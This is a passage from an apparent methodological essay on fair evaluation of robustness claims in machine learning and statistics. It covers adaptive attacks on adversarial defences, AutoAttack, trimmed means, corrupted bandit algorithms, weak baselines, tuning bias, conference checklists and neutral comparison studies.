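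In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues concluded that tests with non-adaptive attacks have "very limited utility". They also advised researchers to report an older defence at its lowest known accuracy. If its inventors claimed 99% and a later attack reduced this to 80%, the baseline is 80%. This is sound advice, but it can make a comparison more lopsided, because the older defence's accuracy then reflects years of attacks, while the new one's may reflect only a few weeks. The new defence needs an equally thorough attack. Carlini and colleagues also suggest attacking an ablation of the new defence, because an attack that fails there too is probably faulty.

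Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They re-tested thirteen recent defences, chosen to illustrate different ideas, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Most were no more robust than a baseline model. Almost all had already been tested against adaptive attacks, but their inventors had often reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence.

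Many papers also claim that a new defence works even better when combined with adversarial training, which trains a model on images that an attack has altered. Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. Testing an existing robust method with and without the new defence can therefore reveal that the defence adds nothing, just as the comparison with the undefended GCN did, as long as both versions face a strong attack.

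### A standard set of attacks

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public ranking that runs the same four attacks on every model. Three use full knowledge of the model, and one uses only its outputs. On the main CIFAR-10 ranking, they may change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 255. Each attack runs only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the previous attacks, so an image counts towards the score only if the model withstands all four. The organisers run the tests themselves. They exclude some kinds of model, such as those with random steps, because standard attacks can make them look more robust than they are.

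This set of attacks, called AutoAttack, usually lowers a model's accuracy nearly as much as the best known attack. It reduced the accuracy of a 2021 model that reached the top of the CIFAR-10 ranking to 66.58%, and adding another attack reduced this only to 66.56%. But AutoAttack can also greatly overestimate robustness. One defence had a reported accuracy of 52.4% under attack. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and a simple attack adapted to the model reduced it to 7.4%. The attack that uses the least information about the model had done much better than the others, which was a warning sign. AutoAttack now flags such cases for further testing.

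*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, automatic checks and variety of attacks. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used benchmark of its kind but criticises it for including no ordinary models. Without them, readers can see which defence is best but not how much accuracy it loses on clean images. *VanillaBench* adds these models and finds that the loss has shrunk but is still substantial, especially on harder datasets. Adversarial training is still the defence that best survives adaptive tests, but according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, it scales poorly to large models and does not protect against kinds of change it was not trained on.

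### When the result depends on the attacker's skill

When defences are compared using adaptive attacks, one can look robust because its evaluator was inexperienced or gave up early. Mujkanovic and colleagues took about half an hour to find a first working attack on one defence and three days to find one on SVD-GCN. An evaluator who allowed one day for each might have declared SVD-GCN robust. Researchers may also try harder to defeat a rival's method than their own. Automation does not solve this, since Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen defences.

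A fixed attack budget removes some of this discretion, because every method gets the same attacks with the same amount of computation, and anyone can repeat the test. But equal effort does not guarantee equally strong attacks, as the fall from 18.5% to 7.4% shows. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore offer their collection of altered graphs only as a minimum test. A defence that fails is not robust, but one that passes must still be tested against an attack designed for it. They point out that SVD-GCN would partly pass if the collection left out the graphs designed to defeat it.

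Proved guarantees do not depend on anyone's skill at attacking. An attack gives an upper limit on a model's worst-case accuracy, and a proof gives a lower limit. Suppose attacks reduce defence A's accuracy to 60% and defence B's to 55%, while proofs guarantee 40% for A and 50% for B. Either could be more robust, because A's worst-case accuracy lies between 40% and 60% and B's between 50% and 55%. If A's guarantee were 56%, A would certainly be more robust to the permitted changes, even if the attacks on it were weak.

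Researchers can also compare guarantees. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) applies one certification method to an ordinary GCN and to a defence called GCORN, and GCORN has the higher guaranteed accuracy for every size of change to the node features. But such comparisons can favour models that are easy to analyse. Croce and colleagues leave guarantees out of RobustBench because guarantees often greatly underestimate robustness, especially for models not trained to be provably robust. Similarly, the regret bound for RCDB guaranteed nothing about a run of 2,000 rounds.

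Outside testers have no stake in the new method, and RobustBench publishes their results when those results lower a model's score, but it is hard to find enough testers. Croce and colleagues report that an earlier site, RobustML, relied entirely on outside evaluations and did not receive them often enough. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-tested existing defences for every ten that proposed new ones. They urge inventors to release their code and trained models, which would save testers a lot of work. The team that re-tested the 2018 conference defences spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them.

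## Do the baselines get the same tuning and the same information?

Even when every method faces an equally strong attack, the new one may have an advantage that the results table doesn't show. Its developers may have used information that a real user would lack, as Di and colleagues did when they gave RCDB the true number of flipped labels. They may also have put more effort into tuning it than into tuning the baselines.

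### Setting a trimming fraction

Many robust methods have a setting that depends on the corruption level ε. For a trimmed mean, it is the fraction to drop from each end, which should be at least ε. Take the earlier simulated data, in which 90% of observations come from N(0,1) and 10% equal m, and suppose a statistician expects only 5% to be bad. Trimming 5% from each end removes half of the bad observations. The other half make up 0.05/0.90 ≈ 0.056 of what remains, so they add about 0.056m to the average. Trimming clean observations from the bottom adds about 0.11, so the total error is about 0.11 + 0.056m.

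| Trimmed from each end | Error, m = 10 | Error, m = 100 | Efficiency on clean normal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the mean) | 1.00 | 10.0 | 100% |
| 5% | 0.67 | 5.67 | 97% |
| 10% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 94% |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 87% |
| Everything but the middle (the median) | 0.14 | 0.14 | 64% |

At m = 100, guessing 5% instead of 10% makes the error 27 times larger. Guessing 20% makes the error slightly smaller than guessing 10% does, but lowers efficiency by 7 points. Trimming too much is more harmful when the clean data are skewed. For exponential waiting times with a mean of 1 and no corruption, increasing the trimming from 10% to 20% raises the bias from 0.17 to 0.24.

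Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, point out that most robust estimators need the user to supply an assumed corruption level β. The guaranteed error bound grows with β, but there is no guarantee if β is below the true level. For the mean of high-dimensional normal data, the bound is of order β√log(1/β), so assuming 20% when the truth is 5% makes it about three times larger. Actual errors can be less sensitive than the bounds. Anderson and Phillips found that varying the assumed level hardly changed the errors of most estimators they tried it on, though PGD got worse when the level was too low.

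### Setting a weight threshold

Bandit algorithms often use the corruption level to decide how much weight an uncertain observation gets. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) introduced the weights that RCDB later adapted. For noise of size 1, its threshold is essentially the same as RCDB's, α = √d/C.

A user who doesn't know C must supply an estimate, C̄. If C̄ is at least C, the regret over T rounds is at most of order d√T + dC̄. If C̄ is too low, He and colleagues guarantee only that regret grows no faster than T, which is true even of a learner that never finds the best option. The table shows an example with d = 5, T = 10,000 and a true C of 50, ignoring constants and logarithms.

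| Estimate C̄ | Threshold α | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.112 | None better than order T |
| 50 | 0.045 | 750 |
| 100 | 0.022 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 0.004 | 3,000 |

Someone who doesn't know C can choose C̄ = √T, which is 100 here. This only doubles the bound for clean data, from 500 to 1,000, but it gives no protection if C is above 100. He et al. prove that any algorithm with a near-optimal guarantee on clean data can suffer regret proportional to T once C reaches the order of √T. An algorithm that knows C can keep a useful guarantee well beyond that point. In an experiment with C far above √T, it may therefore beat an algorithm that doesn't know C simply because it has more information.

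The limit also depends on the threat model, since it applies to an adversary who sees the learner's choice before altering the reward. He and colleagues note that if the adversary has to act first, a technique by Wei and colleagues lets their algorithm match the known-C bound without knowing C.

Readers may need to check a method's theorems to find out what information it needs. Tani and Futami (2026), in *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption*, present an algorithm for rewards that are both corrupted and prone to extreme values. They say in the abstract that it requires no prior knowledge of the total corruption, C. In their theorem for unknown C, however, the user supplies an upper limit on C, and the regret bound grows with that limit. Their main experiments use C = 0 and C = 100, and they report no run in which the algorithm is given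 a wrong value for C.

### Comparing methods that know the level with methods that don't

If a new method receives ε or C, the simplest remedy is to give the baselines the same number. A trimmed mean can then trim slightly more than ε, and an ordinary bandit algorithm can widen its confidence radius. Alternatively, researchers can withhold the true level from every method and run them all at one level chosen in advance, such as 20%, while varying the true level from zero upwards. This also shows how each method performs when the assumed level is wrong. If only the baseline receives the true level, it is partly an oracle, so a new method that matches it has done well.

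A baseline that needs the level can also do without it, at a modest cost. Jain and colleagues give a general recipe, which is easy to follow with the trimmed means above at m = 100:

1. Run the method at several assumed levels. At 5%, 10% and 20%, the estimates are 5.67, 0.21 and 0.16.
2. Write down the guaranteed error at each level, supposing the level is high enough. Here these are 0.11, 0.21 and 0.42.
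3. Choose the lowest level whose estimate is compatible with the estimates at all higher levels. Two estimates are compatible if they differ by no more than the sum of their guaranteed errors.

The estimates at 10% and 20% differ by 0.05, so they are compatible. The estimate at 5% is about 5.5 away from the one at 10%, far more than 0.11 + 0.21, so the recipe rejects it and returns 0.21. A statistician who knew the true level would have got the same answer. In general, the guaranteed error is at most about three times what it would be if the level were known.

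The recipe needs the guaranteed errors, which depend on the spread of the clean data. Jain and colleagues show that no method can achieve the usual accuracy if both the spread and the corruption level could be anything. Suppose nine tenths of the readings are 0 and the rest are 21. The true mean could be 2.1 with no corruption, or 0 with 10% corruption, and no one can tell which from the data. So researchers should also check whether the new method is given the spread. Having this information made a large difference to the Tukey estimator in Klooster and Nielsen's simulations.

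Not knowing the corruption level ε is a much bigger problem when a method has to report its own uncertainty. The median has no setting to tune, but its worst error is 0.14 at 10% corruption and 0.32 at 20%, so a statistician who doesn't know ε can't tell which limit applies. According to *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (2024), the best interval for a normal mean has to be exponentially wider when ε is unknown. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) studies the same problem for data with many dimensions. If a table compared interval widths for methods that are given ε and methods that aren't, the differences would mostly reflect that extra information.

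Even a small uncertainty about the contamination level can greatly increase the amount of data a test needs. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) considers the case where the level is known only to lie within a range, and the natural choice is to plan for the top of it. Suppose a pollster must decide whether 40% or 60% of people would say yes. In the contamination model, an adversary who controls 15% of the answers can bring the two shares to 49% and 51%, and one who controls 16% can bring them to 49.6% and 50.4%. The number of answers needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so the extra percentage point makes the poll about six times larger.

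### Trusted data and known attacks

Some methods receive a small sample known to be clean, which can improve accuracy more than the method itself does. The mean of n clean readings from N(0,1) has a typical error of 1/√n, or about 0.14 for 50 readings. The median of unlimited data has about the same error when 10% of the data is corrupted in the worst way.

*Weaker Than You Think* (2023) documents the same information problem in weakly supervised learning, where models learn from cheap, error-prone labels, though the errors do not come from an adversary. Researchers had used clean validation examples to choose settings for sophisticated methods. Simply training on those examples beat these methods in almost all cases, and on most datasets about ten examples per class were enough. Without any clean examples, the methods did no better than the weak labels themselves. When the methods could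 also train on the clean examples, they barely beat a model trained first on the weak labels and then on the clean ones. So if a robust method has trusted data, the comparison should include an ordinary method trained on the trusted data alone and another trained on both the trusted and untrusted data.

Knowing the kind of attack can help just as much. In the simulated data, all the bad observations are above the clean ones, so a method designed around this could drop only the top 10% and have no error. If the adversary then put the bad observations at −10 instead of 10, the same method would discard good data, keep all the bad data and have an error of 1.3, worse than the ordinary mean's 1.0.

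Tuning can also give a method access to clean data without anyone noticing. Suppose a statistician chooses the trimming fraction whose estimate has the smallest average squared distance from some held-out readings. If 10% of those readings are also bad, this procedure will choose no trimming at all in a large sample, because the mean minimises that distance. Experimenters therefore often tune robust methods on clean data or against the true answer, though a user may have neither. In such experiments, the baselines should be tuned with the same information.

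### Stopping at the right moment

The best-known case of unequal tuning in robustness research is the adversarial training of image classifiers. The attacker alters only the images that the finished model sees, so researchers can tune on data the attacker hasn't changed. Adversarial training usually uses an attack called PGD, which changes each image in several small steps. Many improvements on the standard method had been proposed by 2020, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that stopping the standard method early matched almost all of them.

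On CIFAR-10, the standard method's error under attack fell to 43.2% shortly after the first planned cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training. TRADES, a leading newer method, had a reported error of 43.4%, 8 points lower than the fully trained standard model, but that figure came from a model saved partway through training. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. When they stopped the standard method early, using the same network and attack as the TRADES paper, its error was 42.3%, slightly better than TRADES.

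Using the test images to choose when to stop training would give any method an unfair advantage, so Rice and colleagues also tried choosing with 1,000 images set aside from the training data. With a smaller network, this gave an error of 46.9%, almost the same as the 46.7% from choosing with the test images. Of the other remedies they tried, only extra unlabelled images significantly improved on early stopping.

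Other settings besides stopping time were neglected too. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) compared the implementations of dozens of methods and found that their basic settings were highly inconsistent. A slightly different weight decay, which is a penalty on large weights, could lower accuracy under attack by more than 7%. They thought this difference probably outweighed the gains from the new methods.

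The latest comparisons are more careful. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented over twenty methods, most of them designed to speed up adversarial training. They used the same network and schedule for every method and kept the version of each model that did best under attack on held-out images. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results. Weight averaging means using a running average of the model's weights during training.

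| Method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 44.3% | 116 minutes |
| Standard, with weight averaging | 50.5% | 117 minutes |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 49 minutes |
| LIET | 50.0% | 43 minutes |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 32 minutes |

NuAT is 5.8 points more accurate than the first baseline and 0.4 points less accurate than the second. Pan and Yao say they applied weight averaging to every method, but the separate rows suggest that the first baseline went without it. Comparing NuAT with that baseline would therefore mostly measure the benefit of averaging. NuAT's real advantage is reaching about the same accuracy as the second baseline in less than half the time.

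A method's recommended settings may also fail on a new problem. *SORA* (2026), which introduces another fast method, includes a search well beyond the settings recommended by the inventors of rival methods. No value of ZeroGrad's main setting produced a robust model. ELLE could compete on CIFAR-10 and on a set of medical images, but it needed different settings for each. Pan and Yao also found ELLE unreliable, with an average accuracy of 32% under AutoAttack and a standard deviation of 25 points over three runs. A win over a baseline that fails is much more convincing after a search like this, because readers can rule out poor settings as the cause of the failure.

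### How common are weak baselines?

The best counts come from surveys of subjects other than robustness, so they can't show what share of robustness papers has the problem.

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed papers that use machine learning to solve equations for fluids and related systems faster than ordinary numerical methods. They set two rules for a fair comparison:

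- compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time;
- compare with an efficient numerical method.

The first rule is necessary because a numerical method can always run faster by being less accurate. Of 76 papers that claimed to beat a numerical method, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule, and two more were doubtful. McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons, mostly from highly cited papers, with stronger baselines. The stronger baseline beat the machine-learning method in seven of them.

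In robust statistics, the first rule corresponds to comparing worst-case errors only between estimators with similar efficiency, such as the 10% trimmed mean and the Huber estimator.

Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 papers. In 67.1% of the papers analysed, at least one baseline result was significantly worse than a result already published for the same method. In 38.5% of cases, using the best published figure would have closed at least half of the baseline's gap to the best known method.

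Two thirds of papers can have at least one weak baseline even if most baselines are sound. If a paper has ten baseline results and each has a 10% chance of falling short, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. Ritzert did not correct for the number of comparisons, and counted any difference as significant when neither paper reported a standard deviation. Some of the results may also come from incompatible tests. At most 29.6% of individual results on any dataset fell below the published figure, but that share is still high.

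Language models can now build the missing baselines cheaply. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, took 36 prediction tasks from papers in leading scientific journals, each of which had presented a new deep-learning method. They asked Claude Opus 5 to write a reasonable baseline for each task, without pretrained models or graphics processors and with at most 30 minutes of running time. They measured each baseline's strength as

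(baseline's score − trivial score) / (deep-learning score − trivial score),

where the trivial score comes from a rule such as always predicting the most common class. If the trivial rule scores 50%, the published method 90% and the baseline 88%, the strength is 0.95. The median over the 36 tasks was 0.955, and on 12 tasks the baseline matched or beat the published method.

Of the 157 working scripts, 47 used a neural-network library, so not all of these baselines were simple. The agent could read the published score for most tasks, although it never had the test answers. The tasks came only from papers with public data, so the one-in-three figure may not hold elsewhere. Still, the experiment shows that a decent baseline often takes little effort.

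Smaller studies have found similar results. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes a 2025 re-examination of seven papers on improving language models' reasoning with reinforcement learning. The re-examination found that the papers had significantly under-reported how well the models did before this training. *When Are Predictions Enough?* (Pereira, Ransom and Mitchell, 2026) measured the effect directly in a study of how to combine deepfake detectors. Weakening the baselines increased the new approach's apparent advantage by up to 0.172 in AUROC, a score on which guessing gets 0.5 and perfect detection gets 1. The paper's main comparison used whichever baseline did best on the test data. This favours the baselines, so the remaining advantage of 0.081 is, if anything, too low.

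Robustness research probably has these problems too, since researchers usually run the baselines themselves and robust methods have extra settings to get wrong. A reader who sees a large margin over a baseline therefore has good reason to look up how well that baseline did in other papers. Lower accuracy under attack than in earlier papers may only mean that the attack was stronger. Accuracy on clean data is easier to compare, and if the baseline's clean accuracy is well below its published figure, poor tuning is a likely explanation.

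## Which baselines should a robustness claim be tested against?

The baselines a paper needs depend on what it claims. Running a popular method on clean and corrupted data is enough to show that corruption ruins it. But if researchers claim that a new method improves on existing robust methods, they also have to run at least one of those methods.

In the table, E(method, ε) stands for a method's error at corruption level ε, or its regret in a bandit problem.

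| Baseline | Question | What to calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary method | How much harm does the corruption do? | E(ordinary, ε) − E(ordinary, 0) |
| Best ordinary method | What does protection cost on clean data? | E(new, 0) − E(ordinary, 0) |
| Ablation | Does the robust component help? | E(ablation, ε) − E(new, ε) |
| Simple robust baseline | Is the new method better than one standard protection? | E(simple, ε) − E(new, ε) |
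| Strongest existing robust method | Is it better than what people could already use? | E(existing, ε) − E(new, ε) |
| Oracle | How much room for improvement is left? | E(new, ε) − E(oracle, ε) |

A baseline should get the same routine adjustments as the new method. *Stronger Baseline Models* (Wolfrath et al., 2024) re-examined several published medical prediction models, including a neural network that predicted which COVID-19 patients would die. Only 1.8% of the cases were deaths. The network was designed to handle this imbalance, but its baselines were not adjusted for it. An ordinary logistic regression that gave the deaths more weight had an AUROC of about 0.83, compared with about 0.7 for the network, though the regression's accuracy was slightly lower.

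If researchers can add only one baseline to a comparison with ordinary methods, a simple robust one is usually the best choice. It takes little work, and in some of the preference-learning tests it achieved nearly all of the new method's gain. For methods that choose which variables a model should use, *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026) similarly recommends always including KBest, one of the simplest selection methods, and a baseline that uses all the variables. In the papers it analysed, new methods won between 33% and 100% of their comparisons, and the win rate was generally higher in papers with fewer rivals and datasets.

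Some experiments also need a baseline that ignores the data the adversary can change, such as the graph network that ignores edges. If a robust method can't beat this baseline, users would do better to discard the vulnerable data.

### When an ordinary method is the right baseline

An ordinary method is the right baseline for measuring damage and clean-data cost. Suppose a sample has 100 observations, each of which comes from N(0,1) with probability 1−ε and equals 3 with probability ε. The mean's expected squared error is

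(3ε)² + (1−ε)(1+9ε)/100,

where the first term is squared bias and the second is random variation. The table shows the square root of this, along with the same quantity for the median, from its large-sample formulas.

| Corruption level ε | Mean's typical error | Median's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.100 | 0.125 |
| 1% | 0.108 | 0.127 |
| 2.5% | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| 5% | 0.190 | 0.148 |
| 10% | 0.327 | 0.198 |

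At 10% corruption, the damage to the mean is 0.227. The median does 0.025 worse than the mean on clean data and becomes the better choice only above 2.5% corruption. A paper that tested only the 10% level would report that the median is clearly better and miss this threshold, so users who expect 1% of their data to be bad would choose the wrong estimator.

Sometimes an ordinary method is also the strongest baseline, as the plain mean was for yes-or-no answers and plain DPO was when a targeted attack flipped only 5% of the labels. Beating the ordinary method would be a real achievement in such settings.

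### When no robust rival fits the setting

Many papers on robustness are the first to study their exact problem, as *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* was for ranked lists that users click on. But if the list has only one item, the user either clicks it or doesn't, and the problem becomes an ordinary bandit with rewards of 0 and 1. Existing robust algorithms can run on that special case unchanged. A new method that loses there might still be worth using for longer lists, but readers would know how much performance it gives up to be more general.

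The alternative is to adapt a rival method, but this can go badly wrong. Oh lists two robust algorithms for generalized linear bandits, a class that includes problems with yes-or-no rewards. One of them, by Ye and colleagues, dates from 2023, before RCDB. To use such an algorithm for dueling bandits, a researcher could treat each pair of options as a single arm, described by the difference between their features, and count a win for the first option as a reward of 1. The formula for the probability of a win would then be the same in both problems.

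However, the adapted algorithm would pair the best option with the worst, because that pair is most likely to produce a win. In the simulation by Di and colleagues, the worst option's reward is the negative of the best option's. If the best reward is r, the regret in each round would be 2r − r − (−r) = 2r, which is also the average regret from picking pairs at random. The algorithm could therefore learn the rewards perfectly and still appear no better than random. A fairer adaptation would keep the algorithm's way of estimating rewards but use RCDB's rule for choosing pairs.

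Researchers who adapt a competing method should list every change and check that their code reproduces one of the method's published results on the original problem. They should also run the adapted version on clean data, where a poor result would suggest that the adaptation broke the method. Asking the method's inventors to review the changes takes only an email. If no adaptation works, researchers can still compare against an ablation and a simple robust baseline, and limit their claims to what those comparisons support.

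### What to report

A paper that claims robustness should report:

- Results at zero corruption and at several levels above it, including levels lower and higher than users are likely to face.
- Errors in absolute terms as well as ratios, with the units defined. Oh's formula for regret, for example, gives half the value of Di and colleagues' formula for the same choices.
- Each method's worst result over all the attacks. Averages depend on which conditions the experimenter includes, and *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* warns that adding a large set of conditions can shift an overall ranking.
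- Results when the assumed corruption level is wrong, for example a third of the true level and three times the true level.
- The number of settings tried for each method, their range, and the data used to choose between them. Every method should get the same budget.
- The number of runs, the uncertainty in the differences between methods, and how often each method failed to produce an answer.
- Any robust rival left out, and why.

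It helps to run all the methods on the same simulated problems, because the differences between them usually vary less that way. If the difference between two methods has a standard deviation of s across runs, the standard error of the mean difference over n runs is s/√n. A true difference of s/2 would be only about 1.6 standard errors after 10 runs, but 3 after 36.

### What conference checklists require

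NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, already requires authors to complete a 16-item checklist that covers how they chose their settings, whether they report error bars and how much computing power they used. NeurIPS also asks for code that reproduces the results of the new method and the baselines. But no item covers which baselines the authors chose or why. Authors who compared a robust method only with non-robust ones could truthfully answer "yes" to every applicable question.

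IJCAI, another large AI conference, is more specific about tuning. In its 2026 guidelines, it asks researchers to report how many values they tried for each setting, the range of those values, and the final settings of every algorithm. This information would help readers judge whether RCDB beat an ordinary version of MaxPairUCB or one with a widened confidence radius.

NeurIPS's *2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026) set different rules on comparisons for different types of paper. New methods for real-world applications should be compared with both baseline machine-learning methods and any other approaches in common use. Theory papers need no experiments, and their algorithms don't have to outperform the best existing ones. Di and colleagues' main results are theorems, so under these rules they could have presented their experiment simply as a check on the theory.

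NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026) also says that reviewers should not reject a submission because of a comparison with work that appeared online after March 1, 2026. Authors should still test against such work "to the degree feasible".

NeurIPS is more direct when it evaluates competition proposals, asking whether their baselines are "available and credible". It could add a similar question to its checklist for papers: which existing robust methods apply to this setting, and why did the authors omit any of them?

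### Comparisons by people without a favourite

Authors want their own method to win, even when they follow all this advice. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster, 2013) surveyed 55 papers that compared classification methods on real data. Of these, 43 introduced a new method, and none reported that it did worse than existing ones. The other 12 compared only existing methods, and five of them found no clear winner.

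*On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2021) estimated the size of this bias for methods that prepare DNA data for analysis. The study looked at pairs of methods that researchers had compared more than once. The newer method won 18 of 19 comparisons (95%) in the papers that introduced it, but 64% of later comparisons by researchers who had developed neither method. The newer methods still tended to be better, but much less reliably than the papers introducing them suggested. The study did not measure how large the wins were.

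A more recent review, *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), suggests that little has changed. It covers research on SMOTE, a technique that creates artificial examples of a rare class. Of 69 studies that proposed a method, 68 reported that their method was the best overall. The exception found no advantage over simple baselines, and it was the only study to register its protocol in advance. One study can't show that registration caused this result, but a registered protocol would have prevented the authors from changing the comparison after seeing the results.

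Boulesteix and colleagues set three conditions for a neutral comparison study:

- its main purpose is the comparison, not the introduction of a new method;
- its authors are reasonably neutral;
- they choose the methods, data and measures of performance in a rational way.

*Towards evidence-based computational statistics* (2017) suggests setting criteria for methods, such as use in at least three practical studies or good results in earlier comparisons, and then sampling more or less at random from those that qualify. It adds that the researchers making the comparison should, at least as a group, have about equal experience with every method, for example by bringing together experts in the competing approaches.

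By these conditions, a paper that introduces a robust method can't be a neutral study of that method, but it can still provide neutral evidence about older ones. Oh had no stake in whether RCDB beats MaxPairUCB, so Oh's results for those two are a useful check on Di and colleagues' experiment. Boulesteix and colleagues caution that such results may understate how well the older methods perform, because researchers spend most of their effort on their new method.

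Large neutral studies are possible. *Comparing Variable Selection and Model Averaging Methods for Logistic Regression* (2025) compared 28 existing methods after registering its choice of datasets, methods and measures. *Methods for adjusting for covariate measurement error in flexible modelling* (2026) went further by having separate teams analyse simulated data without knowing the true relationships, so they couldn't tune their methods towards the right answer. Its main weakness is that only one team ran each method, so some differences between methods may reflect the teams' skill.

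This design would suit robustness research well. One team could corrupt the data, and other teams could run the methods without knowing the corruption level or the attack, so no method would receive information that a real user lacks.

### The dueling-bandit experiment, redesigned

The original experiment compared RCDB with three non-robust algorithms under four attacks. The table lists baselines that could support stronger claims.

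| Role | Algorithm |
|---|---|
| Ablation | RCDB with every weight set to 1 and the same confidence radius |
| Best ordinary method | VACDB, which did best in the 2023 tests on clean data |
| Simple robust baseline | MaxPairUCB with its confidence radius widened in proportion to √C |
| Existing robust methods | Versatile-DB and WIWR |
| Oracle | MaxPairUCB, told which labels are false so that it can ignore them |

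VACDB already gives less weight to uncertain comparisons, so the experiment should also keep the three original baselines, which don't. A researcher repeating the test today could add Oh's RCDP-UCB, which has public code, and set its delay measure D to zero.

The first part of the experiment would keep the original 32 fixed options, so that Versatile-DB and WIWR could run unchanged. The second part would offer a new set of options in every round, which is the kind of problem RCDB was designed for. Versatile-DB and WIWR could not run there, so an adapted robust algorithm for generalized linear bandits would replace them.

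In both parts, the adversary would flip 0, 10, 20, 45, 100 or 200 of the 2,000 labels (at most 10%). Algorithms that need an estimate of C would always receive 45, which is about √T, regardless of the true number of flips. The runs with 100 and 200 flips would show what happens when the adversary exceeds the assumed level. A separate test would fix the true number at 45 and give these algorithms estimates of 15, 45 and 135. For RCDB, these estimates correspond to thresholds α of about 0.15, 0.05 and 0.017.

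The experiment would keep the four original attacks. Results under the adversarial and misleading attacks belong in a separate table, because Versatile-DB and WIWR were not designed for attacks that depend on the chosen pair. The experiment also needs attacks adapted to each method. For example, an attacker who knew RCDB's weights would flip only comparisons with an uncertainty of at least α, where each flip can do the most harm, and only when the flip favoured one chosen inferior option.

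The researchers would try the same number of settings for each algorithm on separate simulated problems, then use one setting per algorithm for all attacks. The final results would come from 100 runs per condition. The researchers should use one set of runs to identify each algorithm's worst attack and a fresh set to measure the regret. Otherwise, an attack may look worst partly by chance.

Four plots would present most of the results:

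1. final regret against the number of flips, starting from zero;
2. regret over the 2,000 rounds, with no flips and with 45;
3. regret against the estimate of C;
4. each algorithm's clean-data regret against its worst regret at 45 flips.

The first plot should also show the regret from choosing pairs at random. With the fixed options, that regret is about 8,000 if the five entries of θ* are equal in size, and less otherwise.

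The next table shows how to interpret some possible results, assuming that the differences are large compared with their standard errors.

| Possible result | Claim it would support |
|---|---|
| The ordinary algorithms' regret rises with the number of flips | Flipped labels harm ordinary algorithms |
| RCDB beats its ablation when there are flips | The weights help |
| RCDB beats its ablation but only ties with the widened MaxPairUCB | The weights help, but a simpler protection works as well in runs of this length |
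| RCDB beats Versatile-DB and WIWR on fixed options under the greedy and random attacks | RCDB improves on these rivals even on the simpler problem they were designed for |
| Versatile-DB wins on fixed options, and RCDB beats the adapted rival when options change | RCDB is useful when options change, but users with fixed options should choose Versatile-DB |
| RCDB wins at 45 flips but loses to VACDB at zero | RCDB's protection has a cost, and users need to consider how likely an attack is |
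| RCDB nearly matches the oracle under every attack | Little room for improvement remains under these attacks |

A longer run would test the theory more directly. With 20,000 rounds and 141 flips, the widened MaxPairUCB's regret bound would be about 3.2 times RCDB's, compared with about twice in the original setting. If RCDB's measured advantage grew similarly, this would be good evidence that the weights work for the reason Di and colleagues give.

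### Objections

Researchers should include the ablation and the simple robust baseline even when a rival's inventors have released no code, because these need only the researchers' own code or a small change to an ordinary method. Many published algorithms are also short enough to rewrite from their description, and AI has made this easier, as Ellington and colleagues' 36 automatically written baselines suggest. But a faulty rewrite is unfair to the rival, so the new code should first reproduce a published result. If it can't, the researchers should say so and not claim to beat that rival.

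Competing methods may also rest on different assumptions, as Versatile-DB and RCDB do. It is best to test both methods where both sets of assumptions hold, and then test each where only its own hold. Users could then choose the method whose assumptions seem more realistic. If the older method does worse only where its assumptions fail, the new one is useful in more settings, but it isn't necessarily better where both apply.

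The most serious objection is that these demands are hardest for small groups to meet. Simulations like RCDB's need only modest computation. Ten algorithms, five attacks, six corruption levels and 100 runs make 30,000 runs, or 60 million rounds. If each round took a millisecond, this part of the experiment would take about 17 hours on a single processor core. Training language models takes far more computation, and a small group may not be able to run every competing method at several corruption levels.

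Shared benchmarks can reduce this burden. *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* proposes collections of simulations that grow as researchers contribute new methods and data. If a collection stores results for the right attacks and corruption levels, a small group could run only its own method and compare it with those results. This works less well for adaptive attacks, which someone has to design for each new method.

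Stronger baselines also tend to make results look less impressive, which is a risk for authors. A review by McGreivy and Hakim found that papers with fair comparisons usually reported smaller improvements. Buchka and colleagues therefore ask editors and reviewers to be more tolerant of methods that aren't the best at everything. A small group could then run only an ablation and a simple robust baseline, and publish the modest claim that its new component helps and works better than one standard protection.
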